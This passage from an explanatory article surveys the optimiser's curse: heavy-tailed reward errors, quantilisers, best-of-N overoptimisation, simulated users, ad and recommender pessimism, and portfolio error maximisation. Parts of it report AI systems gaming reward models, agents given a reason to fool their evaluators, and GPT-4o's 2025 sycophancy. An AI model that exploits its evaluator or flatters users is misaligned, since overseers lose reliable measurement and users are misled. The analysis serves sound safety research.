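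Their proof works by making very high rewards slightly more common. Suppose the original model earns a reward above t with probability t⁻³. A new policy earns more than 1,000 in 1% of its answers and otherwise behaves as before. This raises its average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.15. Another policy earns more than a million in one answer in 100,000, which also raises the average by at least 10, but with a divergence of only about 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed, the same two changes would require divergences of about 5,000 and 5 million, so the penalty would prevent them.

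Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit and that the errors and true values are independent and light-tailed.

Tests of two open reward models suggest that their scores have light tails. Scores for 16,000 answers from a language model followed a roughly normal distribution. An optimisation algorithm then searched for text with an extreme score. A policy that produced the best text it found 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

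It is harder to defend the assumption that errors are independent of true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and only plans with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors. Every estimate is unbiased and the errors have light tails, but the errors spread more widely than the true values, so very high estimates come almost entirely from these mediocre plans. However hard the planner searches, it ends up choosing a plan worth no more than about 1.

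Designers can prevent heavy-tailed rewards by capping them, but this can distort the goal. As Kwa and colleagues note, trading profits really do have heavy tails, so an agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit in a paper presented in 2016. A *quantiliser* starts from a *base distribution* of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions people normally take. It ranks these actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it gets closer to full optimisation over the base actions.

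Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it, and c(a) a non-negative cost that the estimates may omit entirely.

1. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantiliser divides each by q, and it gives every other action a probability of zero. So Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. (An action on the boundary gets a reduced share.)
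2. The quantiliser's expected cost is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions, which is at most the sum of D(a) × c(a)/q.
3. That sum is the expected cost of the base distribution divided by q.

When q is 0.01, the quantiliser's expected loss is at most 100 times that of an ordinary action. If one ordinary action in a million causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 0.001 for an ordinary action and at most 0.1 for the quantiliser. An optimiser that mistakenly ranks the harmful action first would choose it every time and lose 1,000. But if 1% of ordinary actions are harmful, the quantiliser could also choose a harmful action every time within this bound.

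A quantiliser also limits how far its plans fall short of a learned model's predictions on average. If the model overestimates the base plans by an average of 0.02, counting underestimates as zero, the plans a 0.01-quantiliser chooses will fall short of their predicted value by at most 2 on average. This limit holds because a quantiliser chooses any plan at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, which also guarantees the coverage that an ordinary offline planner lacks.

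This protection leads to worse plans when errors are harmless. In the example with normal errors, the plans a 0.01-quantiliser picks have an average true value of 1.88, compared with 3.44 for the best-looking of a million plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that weaker optimisation is worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the estimates are sound.

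Carey (2019) found in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that the quantiliser's guarantee requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its estimate. Without that limit, hidden benefits in some base actions may offset hidden harms in others, and the quantiliser might keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. If neither hidden harms nor hidden benefits are limited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

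Carey also tested quantilisers in three games where the agent's score differed from the real aim. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward but was scored on its average forward lean. Full optimisation produced a robot that leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers instead learned to imitate the human-controlled runs with the best scores. They beat the full optimisers in all three games, but only the hopping-robot quantiliser with q = 0.01, which imitated about the top 38 of 3,835 runs, clearly beat imitating all the runs. In the other two games, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, so it was apparently best not to optimise at all.

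### Where does the base distribution come from?

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. Records of human behaviour could supply one, but a quantiliser needs new actions for new situations, so in practice it might sample from a generative model trained on those records. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, objects that this loses the formal guarantee, because the model's actions may be worse than the human ones. Jermyn also considers the method uncompetitive, because with q = 0.01 a quantiliser has to generate about 100 candidates for each one it keeps, and larger models with more training may improve performance more efficiently.

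Repeated use weakens the bound. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1%, so the whole sequence has a base probability of 10⁻²⁰. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that chooses afresh at each step could take all ten, which would make the disaster 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, rather than at most 100 times. Drawing the whole ten-step plan at once keeps the maximum ratio at 100, but it limits the benefit of optimisation in the same way and prevents the system from choosing afresh as events unfold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, says that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

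### Overoptimising a reward model

Most of the evidence on how hard to search comes from studies of reward models for language models. The simplest method is *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Raising N intensifies the search without changing either model.

The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimised answers against each one by best-of-N selection and by reinforcement learning. With more optimisation, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The researchers treated the large model's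 score as the true one, so the experiment could not capture errors that the large model shared with the smaller ones, or mistakes by human raters.

If reward models have light tails, as Kwa and colleagues found, independent errors can't explain this fall. They suggest that errors and true quality are related, because features that wrongly raise a reward model's score may also make an answer worse. They don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in the models Gao and colleagues used.

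*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the same rise and fall with up to 512 answers per question. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The correct answers are known, so this test does not need a second reward model to stand in for the truth.

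Their remedy adapts pessimism to best-of-N selection. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward, much as MOPO subtracts a multiple of its own uncertainty measure.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, followed by the percentage at N = 512.

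| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from searching harder, and accuracy with it was higher than at any N without it. Stopping at the best N without the penalty would therefore have helped less, and finding that N would have required the correct answers.

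On the two harder tests, giving the reward model's scores any weight lowered accuracy, so the system did best when it chose the most typical answer. Yu and colleagues had trained the penalty only on answers to GSM8K problems, which makes its performance on other tests more impressive. But the penalty may partly favour answers in a familiar format. In one of their examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

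Penalties based on the second networks that best reproduced the reward model's representations led to lower accuracy, apparently because those networks also predicted unusual answers well and so failed to flag them.

Best-of-N selection has a guarantee like the quantiliser's. Each of the N samples has probability D(a) of being answer a, so the system returns a with probability at most N × D(a), and its expected harm is at most N times that of a single sample. This guarantee is useful only when errors are rare. If half of the language model's answers are wrong, the bound on the error rate at N = 2 is already 2 × ½ = 1, which allows every returned answer to be wrong.

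Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) instead kept the selected answers close to the language model's ordinary ones. According to Yu and colleagues, this stopped accuracy from falling as N grew, but the method struggled to beat ordinary best-of-N selection with the best choice of N. It penalises every departure from typical answers, including real improvements.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

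Removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained this way with their starting versions on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of written instructions. The trained model's win rate rose during the first few passes through the data, then dropped considerably. Stopping when the error on held-out preferences was lowest did not select the best version, because that error is only loosely related to the quality of new answers.

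An alternative called PEPO trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours answers to which all of them assign a high probability. In simplified form, it gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the models assigns, then rescales these values so that they sum to one. If three models give answer A probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.02, and answer B probabilities of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, PEPO picks B ten times as often as A, although A has the higher average.

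With two or three models, win rates rose and then levelled off instead of falling. At its best point in training, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons starting from a Llama model and 87.2% starting from a Mistral model. The stronger of two earlier pessimistic methods won 70.7% and 82.8%. Choosing the best point by its benchmark score somewhat inflates every method's result. Adding more models eventually made PEPO worse on two of the base models, because each model in the ensemble then learned from less data. The theoretical guarantee covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, and it requires data that cover a good policy.

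### Should an agent search for whatever its evaluator rates highest?

The methods so far still use an evaluator but limit the search against it. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against designing agents to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. A plan that fools the evaluator achieves that aim as well as a good plan does. The agent therefore has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes, and the evaluator has to avoid being fooled by any plan the agent can devise. A more capable agent will find more of these mistakes.

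Turner illustrates the alternative with two children. One cares about working hard, and the other about doing whatever their mother would judge to be hard work. Only the second has a reason to deceive her. Similarly, an agent that cares about an outcome in the world can use its own estimates to choose plans without wanting those estimates to be high. If it suspected a plan looked good only because of a mistake, it would have a reason to reject the plan.

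One reply is that the optimiser's curse affects any agent that picks the highest of several noisy estimates, even one that sincerely wants the best outcome. Turner's argument is therefore stronger against deliberately searching for an evaluator's mistakes than against selecting them by accident.

A defender can answer that such an agent need not compare every possible plan. People usually think of a few promising plans and improve one of them, so errors in their estimates have fewer chances to determine which plan they choose. This resembles a quantiliser's restraint and has the same drawback, which is that when the estimates are good, the agent can miss a better plan that a wider search would have found.

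The argument also leaves open how to give an agent the right aims. Training usually reinforces whatever an evaluator scores highly, so it can select for the evaluator's mistakes even if the finished agent never searches over plans. Amigo and colleagues' humanoid learned to exploit its reward model in this way. Turner has argued elsewhere that agents don't necessarily come to want the reward that shaped them, but an agent that doesn't want the reward may still have learned the habits that earned it.

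## What goes wrong when systems plan against models of users?

Many online services decide what to show a visitor by predicting clicks. Their model of the user is very simple, because it predicts only one response to one item, and the system plans only one step ahead. The optimiser's curse arises even in this case, and models that simulate whole shopping sessions or conversations can go wrong in more ways.

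### Choosing ads by predicted clicks

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) studies companies that buy advertising space for many clients. When a slot on a web page becomes available, such a company predicts the click rate of each ad in its pool, picks the ad with the highest prediction, and bases its bid on that prediction.

Suppose a system picks whichever of two ads has the higher predicted click rate, and both have a true rate of 0.5. Its model predicts either 0.4 or 0.6 for each ad, independently and with equal probability, so the predictions are unbiased. As in Smith and Winkler's example of two equally good options, at least one prediction is too high three times out of four, so the prediction for the chosen ad averages ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.55, which is 10% too high. With ten such ads, the prediction for the chosen ad would almost always be 0.6, or 20% too high. Fan and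 colleagues call this overestimate *maximisation bias*, another name for the optimiser's curse.

Regret is zero in this example because the ads are equally good, but disappointment still costs money because the prediction determines the bid. A company that overestimates the click rate bids too much for the slot and may overcharge the advertiser.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect on real data, using 15 million records from the advertising company Criteo and an open-source click model from Meta. Predicted clicks exceeded actual clicks by 3.23% for the 2% of test ads with the highest predicted click rates, and by 3.94% for the top 10%.

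Their correction, *variance-adjusting debiasing* (VAD), trains the model twice on the same data, with different random starting points and a different order of examples. The differences between the two sets of predictions show how much each prediction depends on chance. VAD then moves every score towards the average score:

corrected score = λ × score + (1 − λ) × average score

λ = 1 − (variance between training runs) / (variance of scores across ads)

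The scores are log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the predicted click rate. If the scores have a variance of 1 across ads and 0.1 between training runs, λ is 0.9. With an average score of −1 (a click rate of 27%), an ad with a score of 1 (73%) is corrected to 0.8 (69%). This is the shrinkage formula again, using the spread of the scores to estimate the variance of the true values. As in Senn's drug example, the correction doesn't depend on how many options the planner chose from.

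The table shows how far predictions exceeded actual clicks, averaged over 40 repetitions. The standard methods are four ways of adjusting predictions to match held-out clicks.

| Correction | Top 2% of ads | Top 10% of ads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23% | 3.94% |
| VAD alone | −0.44% | −0.47% |
| Standard methods | 1.60% to 2.30% | 1.75% to 1.99% |
| Standard methods with VAD | 0.86% to 1.56% | 0.85% to 1.11% |

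VAD alone came closest to zero on average, but its results varied much more between repetitions than those of the combined methods. It also can't detect an error that both training runs share, such as one caused by a feature missing from the data.

Because VAD shrinks every score by the same factor, it never changes which ad the company picks. This suits a company that is satisfied with its ranking and wants accurate bids. But if an ad ranks first only because its estimate is unusually noisy, the company will still pick it but bid less.

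### Learning only from what was shown

The company learns from the ads it has shown but chooses from a much larger pool. This makes some estimates far noisier than others, so the highest predictions are more likely to belong to ads with little data.

Held-out data don't reveal the problem, because they also come from displayed ads. The standard methods in the table adjust predictions to match those ads, which are usually better than the rest of the pool.

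Fan and colleagues simulated a large mismatch, in which people clicked on 72% of the ads in the training data but would have clicked on only 28% of the candidates. Uncorrected predictions for the top 2% were 8.55% too high, and VAD reduced the overestimate to 0.06%. For the Criteo data, they created a milder mismatch by randomly removing test records, with a higher chance of removal for ads that a separate model predicted people would click.

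Every Criteo record includes whether someone clicked, so even the test ads had been shown to people. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well VAD works for kinds of ad that nobody has ever seen. Fan and colleagues also assume that the click rate for a given ad and viewer is the same in the training and test data, which rules out people growing tired of an ad.

### Pessimistic recommendations

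A planner has to lower the scores of poorly tested items by more than those of well-tested items, or the poorly tested ones can win by luck. Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, applied this to a recommender that learns from the logs of an earlier one. The logs contain information about each visitor, the item recommended and whether the visitor clicked. A Bayesian model computes a posterior distribution for each item's click rate. The usual recommender picks the item with the highest central estimate, while the pessimistic one compares a lower quantile of each distribution.

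They tested both in RecoGym, a simulated online shop. In the most restrictive setting, the earlier recommender chose items in proportion to how often the visitor had already viewed them, so it never recommended items the visitor had not viewed. In other settings, it sometimes recommended an item at random. Each training log contained about 800,000 recommendations, and each simulated live test covered another 800,000 per recommender.

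With 250 items and no random recommendations, the usual recommender got clicks on 1.6% of its recommendations, 5.2 percentage points less than it had predicted. The pessimistic version removed this gap and increased clicks by 28%, to about 2%.

Checking average accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The model's predictions on the training logs were slightly too low on average, so adding a constant to correct them would have made the disappointment worse.

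Pessimism helped most when there were many items, little data and few random recommendations. When the earlier recommender had chosen every item at random, all the items had similar uncertainty, so subtracting it hardly changed their order. Pessimism still made the forecasts more accurate, but the number of clicks stayed about the same.

Jeunen and Goethals tested at most 250 items, and they note that real catalogues can contain hundreds of thousands. Using a simulator also let them compare degrees of pessimism against true click rates, which a real service doesn't know. *Inverse propensity weighting* instead corrects for how often the earlier system showed each item, but it can't correct for items the system never showed. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) extends pessimism from single recommendations to ranked lists.

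### Does pessimism favour popular items?

Services tend to show popular items more often, so the planner has more data on those items and penalises them less for uncertainty. Suppose a music service has recommended a familiar song 10,000 times with a click rate of 4%, and a new song 100 times with a click rate of 6%. If the planner subtracts two standard errors from each rate, the familiar song scores 3.6% and the new one 1.3%. The service recommends the familiar song and learns more about it, while the new song's score stays at 1.3%. If 6% is the new song's true rate, the service loses a third of the clicks it could have had, and retraining on the new logs won't correct the mistake.

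However, pessimism doesn't penalise unpopularity itself. A jazz recording that the service has often shown to jazz fans can have a precise estimate for that audience, even if few other people like it. Trusting the raw click rates is also unfair to new songs, because it promotes those that were lucky in their first few plays and drops the unlucky ones.

The loss in this example comes from using an offline method in a service that keeps collecting data. Such a service could reserve a small share of its recommendations for songs it knows little about. Jeunen and Goethals similarly suggest that repeated rounds of logging and learning may require balancing optimism and pessimism. Their main results concern clicks and disappointment, and don't show how strongly pessimism concentrates recommendations on popular items.

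### Simulated shoppers at Taobao

A shop's search engine has to look more than one step ahead, because a customer who buys nothing from the first page of results may turn to the next. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) presents an early simulator of such customers for Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace.

They first ran a random ranking policy on part of the real site and collected about 400 million records. They then trained one model to generate customers with search requests and another to predict whether a customer would buy something, turn the page or leave. They trained the second model alongside an imitation of the search engine to try to make the simulated customers respond realistically to new ranking policies. Finally, an agent learned a ranking policy in the simulator, with a reward of 1 for each purchase.

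Shi and colleagues found that a powerful learning algorithm could easily overfit the simulator, producing a policy that did well with simulated shoppers but poorly with real ones. The simulator was more accurate for policies similar to the one that generated its data, but those policies offered little improvement.

One remedy would be to penalise policies for differing from the original one. The researchers assumed that a shop wouldn't normally have access to its original policy in a usable form, so they looked for a substitute. Each action in their system is a list of numbers that controls the ranking, and in most recorded actions these numbers were small. They therefore reduced the reward for large actions:

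adjusted reward = reward / (1 + ρ × max(size − μ, 0))

An action's size is its length as a vector. With the paper's settings of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, an action of size 0.01 or less keeps all of its reward, and one of size 0.51 keeps two-thirds.

In live comparisons on Taobao, the policy trained with this penalty always sold more than the one trained without it. The simulator was useful despite its errors. In other live tests, customers bought something from 10.1% of the result pages produced by a policy trained in the simulator, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies fitted directly to the records.

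An action's size is only a rough guide to how well the data cover it, because a small action can still be an unusual combination of numbers. The penalty would not reduce the reward for such an action. The random ranking policy probably also helped, because it tried a wider range of actions than an ordinary search engine would.

The simulator also went out of date. Shi and colleagues trained a policy on one day's customers, then tested it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over random ranking shrank with time. When they trained a policy in a simpler simulator that only copied recorded responses, it did worse than random ranking after a month. These policies never ran on the real site during this test, so customers can't have been reacting to them. Either customers' behaviour had changed for other reasons, or the policies had fitted peculiarities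 of the first day.

### Language models as stand-ins for users

Developers of conversational agents now often use a language model to simulate the user. In τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, the model plays a customer with a goal, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle. The agent talks to this customer and can look up and change records in a database. An automatic check then determines whether the agent completed the task, mainly by comparing the database with the correct result.

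Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same role with the same agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information early and rarely showed real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly, while people were more likely to object. The agent succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with people.

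The researchers scored each simulator's similarity to people from 0 to 100, based on how it conversed, how it affected the agent's success and how it rated the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Four models specially trained to simulate users or behave like people scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

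Language models also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall quality by 18%. Replacing the simulated judge with the automatic check wouldn't solve the problem, because the check's results were only weakly related to people's ratings of the conversations. A developer who optimised an agent for either measure could raise its score without making customers any happier.

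An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the customer model between tests of two versions of an agent could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

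They then compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer and chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with people in the United States. The differences were larger within some groups of tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

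Regression to the mean could explain part of the first difference. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the agent was probably unlucky on some of the "impossible" tasks. The second difference is harder to explain this way. The agent's average success rate over all the retail tasks was 67.8% with the same simulator, so tasks that had scored 60% should tend to score slightly higher when repeated. But there were only three tasks at each level, so the result could depend on which tasks were chosen.

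The simulator also represented some people more accurately than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged over difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English speakers. Choosing an agent by its simulated score could therefore be particularly unreliable for the people the agent served worst.

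### Do agents trained on simulated users work with people?

Inflated success rates lead developers to choose the wrong agent only if the inflation changes the agents' ranking. This can happen when some agents depend more than others on cooperative customers. Suppose agent A never checks whether customers have left out details it needs, and succeeds with 80% of simulated customers but only 50% of real ones. Agent B does check, and succeeds with 75% of simulated customers and 60% of real ones. A developer who relies on the simulator picks A, which then succeeds 30 percentage points less often than predicted (the disappointment) and 10 points less often than B would have (the regret).

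The studies by Zhou and Seshadri and their colleagues kept the agent fixed, so they show how simulators differ from people before any agent has been trained to exploit the differences. Evidence from agents trained on simulated users and then tested with people is much more limited.

*UserRL* (2025) reports one such trial. Agents trained with a language model as the user, and then five PhD students in computer science took over that role in two question-and-answer games. The agents tended to do better with the students than with the stricter simulated user. The students sometimes gave subtle hints, despite instructions not to reveal the answers. Five students helping with a research project are a poor guide to how ordinary customers would behave.

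*MIMESIS* (2026) tested agents on nine simulated users not used in their training. The average score rose from 26.1 for agents trained with UserRL to 29.5 for an improved version and 31.1 for a further method, CSD. This is evidence that the gains weren't specific to one simulator. But all nine test users were language models, which may share habits that people lack. Testing on more simulators would miss errors like the cooperative behaviour that Zhou and colleagues observed.

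A natural response is to train agents on more difficult simulated users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared agents trained with ideal users and agents trained with "weak" ones. In one set of tests, the agents trained with weak users did no better with weak users than the agents trained with ideal ones. Their scores fell less when the user became weak, but only because they had started lower. The paper's own method trains the agent to keep track of what a task requires and what information is still missing.

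### The GPT-4o update

Learning from real users avoids the errors of a simulator, but the result depends on which user reactions the developer measures. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

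According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI then ran automated tests, asked experts to try the model and released it to a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

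OpenAI is less certain about why the model became sycophantic. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part". It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thinks user ratings "likely" amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings signal, so its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

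If the ratings were an important cause, random noise is unlikely to be the main explanation. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Averaging ratings across that many users would remove most of the noise. A more plausible explanation is that approval and usefulness usually go together but diverge when training pushes approval higher. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal helps detect bad answers, but the answer with the most approval isn't necessarily the best one.

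The test with real users also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and their patterns of use, so it could not provide an independent check. It may have measured approval correctly, but a larger test of the same kind could have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision by measuring approval more precisely.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer today and trust the model less a month later, which a brief test can't detect. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and block releases over concerns about behaviour even when user tests look good. Under that last rule, the experts' doubts could have stopped the April update.

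## What goes wrong when systems plan against models of markets?

An investor who divides money among several assets faces a form of the optimiser's curse that economists have studied for decades. Market prices show how every asset performed, including those the investor didn't buy, so researchers can estimate regret as well as disappointment, as long as the investor's trades are too small to move prices.

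### Why portfolio optimisers maximise errors

*Mean-variance optimisation*, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, chooses the portfolio with the highest value of:

expected return − ½ × risk aversion × variance of the return

Markowitz optimisation requires an investor to estimate each asset's expected return and variance, and how closely the assets move together. Michaud (1989) argued in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the method's major problem is its tendency to maximise the effects of errors in these estimates. The book chapter *Error Maximization* explains that the optimiser puts too much money into assets whose estimated returns are too high or whose estimated risks and correlations are too low. Adding more assets usually makes this worse.

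DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, measured how much these errors worsen a portfolio's performance. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives a two-asset example. Both assets return 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. They are equally good, so the best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimiser puts 635% of the investor's money into the first asset and −535% into the second. The negative weight is a *short sale*, in which the investor borrows the second asset and sells it to buy more of the first.

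The table shows the consequences, with all returns measured above the risk-free interest rate. The last column is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average of these returns divided by their standard deviation.

| Portfolio | Predicted return | True average return | Standard deviation | True Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each asset | 8.5% | 8% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Optimised | 14.4% | 8% | 26% | 0.31 |
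| Optimised, no short sales | 9% | 8% | 20% | 0.40 |

An error of one percentage point becomes a disappointment of 6.4 points because the optimiser borrows heavily to exploit a difference that doesn't exist. The high correlation makes this bet look almost safe. If the correlation were 0.5, the same error would move the weights only to 59% and 41%.

Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that the danger of small errors in portfolio optimisation was exaggerated. He reasoned that if two assets are very similar, the wrong weights do little harm, and if they are very different, a small error hardly changes the weights. Michaud (2019) disputed this in a comment on Kritzman's article. In a two-asset example, Kritzman's argument holds for an investor who can't sell short, who puts everything into the first asset and loses almost nothing. It fails for an investor who can sell short, because that investor's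 portfolio is much riskier for the same return.

### Optimised portfolios against equal weighting

DeMiguel and colleagues used seven sets of monthly returns to compare 14 ways of choosing a portfolio with simply putting an equal share into each asset. For each method, they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, held the resulting portfolio for a month, then moved the window forward and repeated the process. None of the 14 methods was consistently better than equal weighting.

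The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios from the 2006 draft for ordinary mean-variance optimisation. "With hindsight" means the optimiser used the whole record, including the months it was scored on.

| Assets | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, plus four factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

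DeMiguel and colleagues treat the first column as the result an investor could get without estimation error. It probably overstates that result, because the weights are chosen and scored on the same returns. The second column is below equal weighting in every row, so estimation error reduced performance by more than optimisation improved it.

They also calculated how much data optimisation needs. Let S be the true Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio, E that of equal weights, N the number of assets and M the number of months. If the investor knows the risks and has to estimate only the expected returns, optimisation does better on average when:

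S² − E² > N/M

The left side is the gain from optimising with correct inputs, and the right side is the loss from estimating N expected returns from M months of data. With monthly ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, roughly those of the US stock market, 25 assets require about 3,100 months of data and 50 require about 6,200, or more than 500 years. Estimating the risks as well raises these figures only a little, so most of the loss comes from errors in the expected returns.

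Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, discusses a popular version of this result, that optimisation needs about 500 years of data to beat equal weighting. The figure depends heavily on how much optimisation could gain. With ratios of 0.4 and 0.2, optimisation across 25 assets would need about 208 months of data. In one simulated market, the ratios were 0.1477 and 0.1466, so an investor would lose almost nothing by never optimising. With 50 assets, optimisation in that market would have needed 158,043 months of data, or about 13,000 years.

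### Shrinkage and limits on weights

Shrinkage is a natural remedy because the expected returns are noisy estimates. DeMiguel and colleagues tested a version that moved each asset's estimated return 31% to 66% of the way towards a common value. This improved the Sharpe ratio only slightly, because the portfolio weights were still far too extreme.

Banning short sales also works as shrinkage. In the two-asset example, the ban has the same effect as raising the second asset's estimated return from 8% to 8.91%, which removes most of the false difference. However, a ban alone did not beat equal weighting in four of the six datasets for which the draft gives results.

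Investors can go further by ignoring expected returns and choosing the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance. For the international indexes, this kept the weight on the world index between −140% and 124%, whereas ordinary optimisation produced weights, both positive and negative, of more than 100,000%. Adding a ban on short sales made this one of the best optimised methods. Robust planning gives a similar result. According to the draft, one max-min method mixes the ordinary optimised portfolio with the lowest-variance one, using more of the latter the less the investor trusts the estimates.

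Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek replied in 2012 that equal weighting had outperformed optimisation largely because of the study's design. The version of optimisation the study tested aims for portfolios with high estimated returns, which carry the most estimation risk and require the most trading. When they tested less aggressive versions, optimisation often beat equal weighting, although trading costs could cancel the advantage. This supports Michaud's original position. Michaud considered optimisation better than many improvised methods at using information and respecting a client's constraints, and did not argue that investors should abandon it.

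### The best of many worthless strategies

A trading firm searching for a strategy has far more options than an investor with 25 assets. One common rule is to own a share whenever its average price over the last m days is above its average over the last n days, where m is smaller than n. If m and n can each be any whole number of days up to 200, the rule has 19,900 versions. The firm can test each version on past market data (a backtest) and keep the one with the highest Sharpe ratio.

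Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the winner will look if no version has any value. Suppose each of N strategies has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, their results are independent, and the backtest covers one year. The estimated annual ratios then have a standard deviation of about 1, and the highest averages approximately:

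(1 − g) × Z(1 − 1/N) + g × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here g is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), e is about 2.718, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

For N = 10, the two Z values are 1.28 and 1.79, and the formula gives 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57. The exact average is 1.54, as in the earlier example of ten equally good options. For N = 1,000, the Z values are 3.09 and 3.38, giving 3.26. Investors would usually regard a Sharpe ratio above 2 as excellent, but a firm that tests a thousand useless strategies on a year of data can expect the best one to exceed that.

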